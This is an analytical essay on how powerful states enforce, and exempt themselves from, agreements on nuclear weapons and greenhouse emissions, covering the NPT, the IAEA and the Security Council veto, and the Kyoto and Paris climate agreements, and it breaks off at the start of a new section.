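# Enforcement and exemptions for strong states in agreements on nuclear weapons, greenhouse emissions and AI

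## What the agreements require and who is left out

International agreements on dangerous technologies are treaties, or sometimes looser arrangements, in which governments promise to limit something each could do on its own, such as building nuclear weapons, burning coal and oil without restraint or, in proposals now under discussion, training the most capable AI systems. No higher authority can make governments keep these promises. States have to inspect, penalise and occasionally fight one another, and those with the most money and the strongest armed forces do most of this. These strong states, meaning states that others cannot punish without seriously harming themselves, also have the most say over the rules, and often choose rules that bind them less than everyone else. The main examples are the United States, China and Russia, along with the European Union in trade. Scholars and diplomats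 disagree about whether such exemptions are necessary for any enforcement or are a reason agreements weaken. Much of the evidence comes from agreements on nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The founding members explained in the preamble that they believed the spread of nuclear weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They therefore divided the world into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, and sought to keep the first, smaller group from growing.

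Article IX(3) of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested in October 1964. A state that first tested after that date is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many warheads it builds. India, which first tested in 1974, could therefore join only by giving up its arsenal. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

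Article I of the NPT, reproduced in the IAEA's *Text of the NPT* (1985), bars the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping or encouraging any non-nuclear-weapon state to acquire them. It does not limit what the five build for themselves. Article II bars every other party from receiving, manufacturing or otherwise acquiring nuclear weapons, and from seeking help in making them.

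Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and place all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has volunteered some of its civilian plants for safeguards.

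In return, Article IV gives non-nuclear-weapon states a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Article VI contains no deadline, target number or provision for inspectors, and whether the five nuclear-weapon states have honoured it has long been disputed.

Any party may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it alone judges whether they are serious enough. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving or for cheating.

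### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps an agreement. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks it or a state that stays outside it. The nuclear system gives these tasks to different bodies. The IAEA handles verification, and the strongest penalties it can impose on its own authority are to withdraw technical help, ask for the return of material and equipment it has supplied, and suspend the privileges of membership. Heavier penalties within the UN system require Security Council action.

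Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute sets out how a case of non-compliance reaches the Security Council. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who reports it to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board calls on the offender to comply and reports the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this chain as automatic "in theory", because the statute uses the word "shall" at every step. Article III.B.4 also requires the agency to notify the Council of any question within the Council's competence. The Board invoked both articles when it found against Iran in September 2005, according to the Arms Control Association. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

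In practice the Board's members vote on whether to report a breach to the Council, and they can delay doing so. On 12 June 2025 they again found Iran in breach, because it had failed to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The UK government's statement to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), said that the resolution left the timing of any report to the Council for later. On 13 June Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States soon followed. The Board did not report Iran to the Council until 9 September 2026, when 23 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and 8 abstained (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). No state has a veto on the Board, so Russia and China could not block the report.

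The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states can block enforcement because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a substantive Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any permanent member. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but the Charter has no such rule for votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto penalties against itself or an ally. Murphy judged concrete action against Iran unlikely because its allies Russia and China could veto it.

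Permanent members of the Security Council do not always use their veto. Between 2006 and 2010, Russia and China voted for a series of resolutions demanding, among other things, that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. Iran ignored most of their requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). When the Council lifted its sanctions as part of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, it set up a procedure in which a veto could help restore them. After a complaint of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany triggered this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions had lawfully returned.

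Iran's case also shows that stronger enforcement can coincide with weaker verification. No Security Council resolution authorised the bombing, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Murphy reports that the agency does not know how much of it survives.

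### What the climate agreements ask

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, commits its parties to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that avoids dangerous interference with the climate. All parties must report their emissions and adopt programmes to limit them, but the convention sets no binding cap. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, which agreed to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels. Annex II lists the richer members of that group, which must also help poorer countries meet the costs. The lists reflect countries' wealth in 1992. A Center for Global Development working paper, *Comparative analysis greenhouse gas emissions developed and developing countries* (2026), attributes about half of all emissions since 1850 to the Annex I countries, and less than 40% to the 23 countries in Annex II.

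The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits on emissions based on this division. Industrialised countries accepted individual caps, designed to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level in the years 2008 to 2012, and could trade unused allowances with one another. Developing countries, including China and India, had no caps. A country that exceeded its cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30% of the excess as a penalty, and lost the right to sell allowances in the meantime. These penalties could apply only to countries that had joined the protocol and chose to stay, and the United States signed it but never ratified it.

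The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced jointly negotiated emissions caps with plans that each government writes for itself. It aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue a limit of 1.5°C. Every party submits a plan, called a nationally determined contribution. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that each party should make its plan more ambitious at each five-year update. Parties are legally required to submit a plan, pursue measures towards it and report on progress, but not to reach the target. The agreement's compliance committee must work in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way, so the agreement has a system of verification but almost no enforcement.

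### Legal, procedural and practical exemptions

A strong state can escape an agreement's demands because the text exempts it, because the procedure for applying the text lets it avoid them, or because nobody will penalize it for not complying.

A *legal exemption* exists where a treaty requires less of some states than of others. The NPT is the clearest example, since it lets France keep and replace its warheads but bars Germany from building any. A *procedural exemption* exists where a state can block action against itself or its allies. Russia, for example, may legally veto Security Council sanctions on Iran. The veto would leave Iran's obligations unchanged but prevent the Council from enforcing them through those sanctions.

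A state has a *practical exemption* when it is formally bound by an agreement but can leave or violate it without serious punishment. The United States gave notice of its withdrawal from Paris on 27 January 2025 and ceased to be a party one year later, according to the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notification. In 2025, while it was still a member, its emissions rose by 2.2%. KJZZ's *United Nations report highlights significant increase in U.S. climate pollution* (2026) describes it as the only major economy with a steep increase that year. The United States is also leaving the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* notes that no other country has announced such a step. Both treaties allow any party to leave on a year's notice without penalty.

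An exit clause gives a state a practical exemption only if other states are unable or unwilling to act against its departure. North Korea invoked the NPT's withdrawal clause, Article X, but after its first nuclear test in 2006 all five permanent members of the Security Council voted for sanctions against it. One state can also have several kinds of exemption. The United States has a legal one under the NPT, a procedural one in the Security Council and a practical one on climate.

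Treaties also make allowances for weak states, but for a different reason. The IAEA suspends most routine inspection in countries that hold very little nuclear material. Paris lets the least developed countries and small islands submit plans that reflect their circumstances. An agreement loses little from these allowances because these states have little to inspect or to cut. The least developed countries produce about 3% of global emissions, according to figures in Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer*. Strong states get allowances because the other states could not reach an agreement without them, or could not force them to comply with one. Over time, both reasons can come to apply to the same state. Kyoto spared China a cap because it was a developing country, and China is now both a strong state and by a wide margin the largest emitter.

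### Where the warheads and the emissions are

*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that nine states held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The United States and Russia own roughly 86% of them. China's total is much smaller but growing, and rose from around 600 to 620 during 2025, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). All these figures are estimates, because most of the nine states publish little or nothing about their stockpiles.

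The European Union maintains EDGAR, a database of every country's greenhouse gas emissions. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) gives EDGAR's latest national shares of global emissions. The table lists the six largest emitters and their nuclear arsenals.

| Emitter | Share of world greenhouse emissions, 2025 | Warheads, start of 2026 | Position under the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
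| China | 29.5% | 620 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| United States | 11.1% | 5,042 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| India | 8.3% | 190 | Never joined |
| European Union | 5.8% | 370 (all French) | France is a nuclear-weapon state; other members are not |
| Russia | 4.8% | 5,420 | Nuclear-weapon state |
| Indonesia | 2.5% | None | Non-nuclear-weapon state |

The other warheads belong to the United Kingdom (225), Pakistan (170), Israel (90) and North Korea (60). The UN Environment Programme estimates total emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes, compared with EDGAR's 55 billion, but lists the same six top emitters. The order is different per person, according to the Programme's figures reported in Business Standard's *India likely to meet climate targets* (2026): 17.6 tonnes in the United States, 11.4 in China and 3.1 in India, compared with a world average of 6.4.

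Three of the four largest national emitters are nuclear-weapon states with a veto, and nuclear and climate agreements require very different things of them. The NPT mainly restricts states that do not have nuclear weapons. It requires less of the five nuclear-weapon states, and their firmest obligation, the Article I promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to others, mostly suits them anyway. If all the other parties comply, the treaty achieves its first purpose of preventing more members from acquiring nuclear weapons, even if the five disarm no further.

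Warming stops only when the world's net emissions reach zero, so a climate agreement cannot succeed without the largest emitters. China, the United States and Russia together produced about 45% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025. If every other country had cut its emissions to zero that year, those three would still have released about 25 billion tonnes. A climate agreement therefore has to require the most from the largest emitters, several of which other states cannot easily punish.

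## The case for letting strong states enforce the rules and exempt themselves

Punishing a state that breaks an agreement also hurts the state that does the punishing. Sanctions shut the punisher's own exporters out of a market, pressure on an ally strains the alliance, and bombing risks a war. Other members benefit without bearing these losses and risks, so each has a reason to leave enforcement to someone else. Those who defend exemptions for strong states conclude that a state will enforce an agreement only if it stands to lose a lot from violations and has the money and force to withstand the consequences of punishing them. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union met both conditions. They could threaten or restrain countries without nuclear weapons at will, and they had a reason to enforce the rules because each new nuclear-armed country would have reduced this advantage.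 On this view, strong states would lose their reason to enforce a treaty if it took the advantage away.

### Great powers as managers

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, set out an older and more general version of this idea in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). He counted a state as a great power only if it ranked among the strongest militarily and other states recognised it as having special rights and duties. He thought great powers keep order by managing their relations with one another (preserving a balance of power, controlling crises and limiting wars) and by using their strength over other states, either separately in their own regions or together. He added that the arrangement depends on smaller states accepting it, which they will not do for long if the great powers ignore their demands for change.

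In *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson calls the legal form of this arrangement "legalized hegemony", in which a few powerful states hold privileges that smaller states recognise in law, while treating one another as roughly equal. Simpson traces the practice from the Congress of Vienna in 1815 to the UN Charter of 1945. When smaller states objected to the veto at the conference that adopted the Charter, Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation told them they could have a Charter with a veto or no Charter at all. By his own account, he tore up a copy of the draft as he said it. The great powers' threat to stay out was credible, and the smaller states gave way.

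### Coe and Vaynman's model of collusion

Bull and Simpson describe what great powers do but say less about when enforcement is worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman (2015) addressed that question for nuclear weapons in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Scholars had usually explained the NPT either as a cartel, in which states with the bomb imposed a discriminatory rule on the rest, or as a grand bargain, in which the rest willingly gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman combined the two explanations in a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of what each state will do given what it expects the others to do.

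The actors are two superpowers that already have nuclear weapons and a larger number of states that might build them. Most of these other states would prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one where they and all their neighbours have the bomb. A few "spoilers" want the bomb regardless. The superpowers can force a state to give up its programme, but doing so has a downside for them each time.

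If nobody stopped the spoilers, their neighbours would fall behind and have reason to arm too. Widespread restraint therefore requires the superpowers to coerce the spoilers, as in a cartel. They can do this only if there are few spoilers, so most states must comply willingly, as in a grand bargain. The historian Hal Brands, reviewing the article in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), points out that the willing states' restraint in turn depends on enforcement. A government can more easily do without the bomb if it expects the great powers to stop its rivals from getting one.

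In the model, both superpowers must take part, because acting together lets them share the burden and protects each from exploitation by the other. If Washington had disarmed its allies while Moscow armed its own, the United States would have used its resources to weaken its own side. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of other states.

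They argue that the superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but that each still saw advantages in letting some of its client states have nuclear weapons. France then tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later, while China became Moscow's open rival. Dealing with allies that grew more defiant once they had the bomb made both superpowers more willing to accept sacrifices to stop other states from getting it.

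To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman documented collusion between the superpowers in negotiating and enforcing the NPT, and assembled data on how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. The reactions fitted the model's predictions. Coe and Vaynman also conclude, contrary to earlier statistical studies, that the treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. This conclusion is less secure than their finding of collusion, because they derive it from the theory. Data on the superpowers' reactions cannot by themselves show how many states would otherwise have built a bomb.

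Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian, disputes the explanation of why collusion began. In his review he argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the United States changed course once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Both governments then wanted to stabilise Europe, and they tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons partly for that reason. The disagreement matters for future enforcement because if troublesome allies are enough to make great powers collude, they might do so even when their wider relations are poor, whereas if Nuti is right, collusion depends on those relations.

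### How Washington and Moscow drafted the treaty

In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. In the test-ban diplomacy of the time, according to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, quoted in Global Security Review, the United States offered to take responsibility for keeping its allies non-nuclear if the Soviet Union did the same for its own. Carl Robichaud, in the magazine *Asterisk*, calls what followed a "tacit partnership", with serious negotiations starting in Geneva in 1965.

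The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in operating nuclear missiles. Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. Washington let the plan drop, and by the end of 1966 the two sides had largely settled what became Article I, the ban on transfers. Their wording left the United States free to keep its own weapons on allied territory under American control. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG" (West Germany), and added that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Nuti takes the remark from research by Balazs Szalontai.

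The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva, which gave them control of the text. On 24 August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They added that article in January 1968 and presented a joint draft that March. The UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

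Mexico and several non-aligned states did win changes. They pressed for firmer language on civilian technology and disarmament, which became Articles IV and VI. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that the superpowers could not dictate terms because they could not force everyone else to give up the right to build nuclear weapons. Nor could anyone force the nuclear-armed states to disarm. The rules therefore had to serve the main interests of the states without the bomb while tolerating, at least for a time, the weapons of those that had it.

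At first the treaty restrained few of the countries that worried the United States. India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out, as did France and China. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". He thinks India's nuclear test in 1974 did more to start serious enforcement. Afterwards the United States renewed its promises to protect allies that went without the bomb, the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own alliance, and exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common restrictions. Even so, Robichaud thinks few states have nuclear weapons mainly because most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against them. This matches the voluntary part of Coe and Vaynman's model.

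### Pressing allies to stop

The American effort went well beyond the treaty. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that since 1945 the United States has consistently tried to slow, halt or reverse the spread of nuclear weapons, and to limit the consequences when it failed. Its tools included treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, and it used them on "friend and foe alike". Gavin says it wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action. He regards any benefit to the rest of the world as a welcome by-product.

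According to a leading theory of nuclear weapons, the theory of the nuclear revolution, countries that can destroy each other become cautious, so a few more nuclear powers might even make the world safer. Gavin's *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) criticises this school for failing to predict or explain American non-proliferation policy. The motives described above help explain that policy, because a government that wants to remain free to intervene abroad has good reason to oppose new nuclear powers, even if it expects them to be cautious.

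South Korea and Taiwan show how this pressure worked on allies. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs from spent reactor fuel. American officials warned in 1975 and 1976 that the purchase would endanger financing for South Korea's next power reactor and, eventually, its security relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and abandoned the French plant in early 1976.

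Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but it was running a Canadian-built research reactor well suited to making plutonium, and its scientists were working on reprocessing, which extracts the plutonium from used fuel. Taiwan depended on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, especially after it lost China's seat at the UN in 1971. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised in September 1976 to stop all reprocessing work, and the following year the United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the facilities. Secret work later resumed. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist passed information to the CIA, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

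The United States did not need a Security Council vote in either case. It could threaten to withhold things that both governments badly needed and that no other great power was offering to supply instead. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads of its own, but this exemption did not prevent it from enforcing the rule, and its nuclear protection was part of what it could threaten to withdraw.

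Washington was more lenient with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. It tried to stop all three from building weapons and, when that failed, settled for understandings that they would not test or reveal them. In a study of these cases that the 2017 forum also reviewed, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argue that these understandings continued non-proliferation policy, since an open test might have prompted other states to follow. But Washington also wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but "we will now set that aside for the time being". Moscow similarly refrained from criticising India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear-armed India could help balance China.

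### What selective enforcement costs

A simple calculation shows how much this leniency can weaken deterrence. Suppose a bomb is worth 10 to a state that is considering building one, and that doing without it is worth 0. There is a probability of 0.6 that the enforcer catches the state, stops it and imposes a penalty P. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, the state gets its bomb. The threat deters it if the expected value of trying is below zero:

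0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × P < 0, so P > 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7.

Now suppose the enforcer ignores half the cases it catches, and the state cannot tell in advance whether it will be one of them. The chance of punishment falls to 0.3, and the chance of getting the bomb rises to 0.7:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × P < 0, so P > 7 ÷ 0.3, or about 23.3.

Halving enforcement multiplies the necessary penalty by three and a half, because it makes punishment rarer and success more likely. A penalty that high may not be available, since a government can lose only so much from a cancelled loan or arms sale. A security guarantee can help by making the bomb less valuable. If American protection reduces the bomb's value from 10 to 5, a penalty above 3.3 is enough at the original odds.

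If the enforcer predictably spares its friends, however, a hostile state still faces a 0.6 chance of punishment, so a penalty above 6.7 deters it. No penalty deters a favoured ally, because the ally does not expect to be punished.

The enforcer must also find acting worthwhile. Let L be its loss if the other state gets a bomb, s the chance that acting prevents this, and c its loss from acting, including any damage to useful relationships. If we ignore the effect on future cases, the enforcer acts only if s × L > c. The table applies this condition to invented numbers.

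| Situation | s | L | c | s × L | Does the enforcer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target depends on the enforcer | 0.75 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| The enforcer needs the target's help against a rival | 0.75 | 8 | 7 | 6 | No |
| A rival great power protects the target | 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 2 | No |
| The enforcer has disarmed and has no nuclear advantage to protect | 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 3 | No |
| The enforcer has disarmed and feels more exposed to attack | 0.75 | 8 | 4 | 6 | Yes |

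South Korea in 1975 resembles the first situation and Pakistan after 1979 the second. The argument for exemptions is most open to dispute when the enforcer has disarmed. Suppose half of the original loss of 8 is lost freedom of action and half is the danger of attack. An enforcer that gives up its own weapons has no nuclear advantage left to protect, so only the danger of attack remains, and a loss of 4 is too small to justify acting. But without a nuclear deterrent, it may fear a new nuclear power much more. If that fear doubles, the loss is 8 again and enforcement is worthwhile without any exemption. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has disarmed, so the historical record cannot show which effect would be larger.

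The record supports the narrower claim that exempt states can be willing and effective enforcers. Critics reply that unkept promises to disarm gradually make other members less willing to comply. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this would matter a great deal because the superpowers can coerce only a few states.

### The Shenzhen declaration and the need for agreement

A recent statement by the United States, China and Russia resembles the joint management that Bull described. Their presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the meeting as the first summit of the three countries. The White House announced the outcome as a joint statement, according to *Tripartite agreement between America, Russia and China to reduce nuclear risks* (2026) on the Egyptian news site El Balad.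 *Full text* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, gives the declaration in English.

It has four points. As permanent members of the Security Council, the three countries committed themselves to reforming the UN. They also planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products. They affirmed the immunity of state officials and warned that the International Criminal Court "must not abuse" its jurisdiction. Finally, the presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

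The declaration therefore combines a promise to discuss restraining others with a claim to protection from an international court. That protection would immediately benefit President Putin, for whom the court issued an arrest warrant in 2023. Beijing and Moscow had already said in a joint statement in May 2025 that nuclear-weapon states have particular responsibilities for global security, according to Daily Pakistan's *China, Russia call for end to cold war mentality among nuclear powers*.

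The declaration is weak evidence that the three countries will enforce anything together. It set no timetable for the dialogue and created no means of enforcement, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Head Topics' *US Russia China Sign Symbolic Peace Declaration at Shenzhen Summit* (2026). It also did not announce talks on reducing the three countries' own arsenals, which China has long rejected because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February. The declaration did not mention AI, as Newsbomb's *"A nuclear war must not be fought"* (2026) noted, although Trump said he had discussed AI with Xi.

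The theory of joint enforcement explains why strong states punish others when they agree on whom to punish. Its greatest weakness is that it includes no way for them to settle a disagreement or punish one another. Coe and Vaynman built their model for two superpowers. In the 2017 forum the political scientist Julia Macdonald asked what would happen if the United States became unwilling or unable to enforce the rules, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union had. Nuti's reading of the Cold War gives little reassurance, since he concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation mainly when they had nothing more urgent to do.

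Some scholars think this weakening has begun. Anderson, Bell and Tretter argue in *The End of Inhibition?* (2023) that American non-proliferation policy is becoming less effective. Petrovics warns in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is eroding the system that superpower cooperation once supported, though she believes renewed cooperation would still serve all three. In May 2026, Xi and Putin publicly attacked the nuclear policy of the United States, whose president they would later meet in Shenzhen (Gulf Today, *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible N-policy at summit*, 2026). The three countries also disagreed over Iran, the most pressing enforcement case. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council ten weeks before they promised in Shenzhen to discuss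 preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

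## The case that exemptions weaken the rules

States without nuclear weapons complain that the Non-Proliferation Treaty holds them to stricter rules than the five nuclear-weapon states. They gave up the bomb when they joined, and inspectors check that they comply. The five promised only to negotiate on disarmament, in Article VI, with no deadline. All five still have nuclear weapons and are modernising them, according to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), a sharply critical account by a former IAEA official.

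Critics also argue, on practical grounds, that the treaty depends on most states complying willingly. If those states conclude that they gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise nobody intends to keep, some may reconsider whether to build them, and others may stop helping to restrain the states that do.

The nuclear-weapon states can reply that they have cut their arsenals. Malaysia's delegate told the treaty's 1995 conference that the two largest arsenals held 40,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia now have about 10,500. Critics answer that Article VI concerns ending the arms race and negotiating disarmament, and that a smaller arsenal can still be permanent. *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States* (Müller and Wunderlich, 2020) also describes a dispute over the treaty's aims, in which the nuclear-weapon states other than China put non-proliferation above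 disarmament, while most other members give the two equal weight.

### The treaty becomes permanent

In the 1960s both superpowers wanted a treaty with no end date, but other governments refused. Switzerland argued that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely unless the nuclear powers were moving towards disarmament (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, *A subtle call to greatness*, 2025). The negotiators settled on a term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

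This arrangement gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. Suppose the treaty is worth V to a nuclear-weapon state, a disarmament measure would leave it worse off by d, and refusing the measure raises the chance that the treaty lapses by q. The state should agree to the measure if q × V > d. If V is 10 and d is 2, agreeing is the better choice only if refusal raises the chance of collapse by more than 20 percentage points. Indefinite extension brings q close to zero, though individual members can still threaten to leave. But the bargaining power was always limited, because states without nuclear weapons would also suffer if the treaty lapsed and their neighbours armed.

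The Clinton administration wanted an indefinite extension without conditions. It needed a majority of all the parties, including absent ones, and only 84 of 140 had attended the previous conference in 1990. American officials expected most of the absentees to support them, so they tried to raise attendance and proposed meeting in New York instead of Geneva. In the end 175 states took part. A Canadian proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors and a rival Indonesian proposal had 14, according to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995). Malaysia and other supporters of the rival plan wanted successive 25-year periods, which would have kept the treaty in force while giving members regular chances to judge the nuclear-weapon states.

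The conference adopted the extension without a vote. Its president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked the delegates to accept that a majority supported it, and nobody objected. Malaysia then said there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have ended differently. It called the result a "carte blanche" for the nuclear-weapon states. China, one of those five states, said nobody should read the decision as perpetuating their right to nuclear weapons.

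Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe the extension as part of a package. Members also agreed to strengthen the treaty's five-yearly reviews and adopted a programme of disarmament measures. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Many states later argued that the extension depended on these commitments. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, traces this reading to the order in which the conference adopted the commitments.

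The results have been poor. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996, as the programme required, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. Russia ratified it and then withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons have not led to a treaty, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist.

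Craig and colleagues think the United States gave up very little in 1995. If it had only wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they argue, it could have secured the treaty's extension more easily by accepting the majority's demand for firmer disarmament commitments. They infer that it wanted to protect its own freedom of action, much as Gavin does about American policy since 1945. But their history also counts against the claim that unfair rules soon collapse. With the Soviet Union gone, the United States could press friends and former Soviet clients harder, and enforcement became stronger while the nuclear-weapon states avoided binding commitments to disarm.

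### From the World Court to the ban treaty

The UN General Assembly had meanwhile asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges found that it would generally be illegal, but could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. They split seven to seven on this part of the answer, which passed on the president's casting vote. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) gives their unanimous finding that states must "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament.

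These words matter because Article VI mentions only pursuing negotiations. On the Court's reading, a state cannot meet its obligation by negotiating forever. But the opinion was advisory, and according to Ware's *The World Court and Nuclear Weapons*, the nuclear-weapon states declared that their policies already complied with it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in such disputes. The other six had a procedural exemption, because the Court could not hear a case against them without their consent. In 2016 the Court dismissed the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan without deciding whether any state had broken the obligation.

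Political promises were no more reliable. In 2000 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the members of the NPT agreed on thirteen practical steps. Five years later the Bush administration, with support from Russia and France, refused to honour past agreements, arguing that another government had made them in different circumstances. Müller and Wunderlich think this ended any realistic hope of disarming step by step under the treaty, since members could not build on measures that the next government might discard.

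Campaigners and sympathetic governments then copied the negotiations that had produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. They worked outside the usual forums, where the great powers could block a text, and based their argument on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing and using them. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did the rest of NATO, Japan, South Korea and Australia. By May 2026 the treaty had 99 parties, according to Rauf, and none of the five recognised nuclear powers had attended a meeting of the parties, even as an observer.

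The ban treaty exempts none of its members, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Its negotiators chose weak provisions for inspection and enforcement, partly because they were in a hurry and partly because some participants resisted stricter rules. Müller and Wunderlich point out that enforcement in a world without nuclear weapons could not be subject to a veto. Neither the ban treaty nor the NPT solves this problem. The ban treaty is good evidence that states resent the NPT's exemption, but not that resentment leads them to build the bomb, since its members responded by accepting a second, stricter prohibition on themselves.

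### Exemptions beyond the original five

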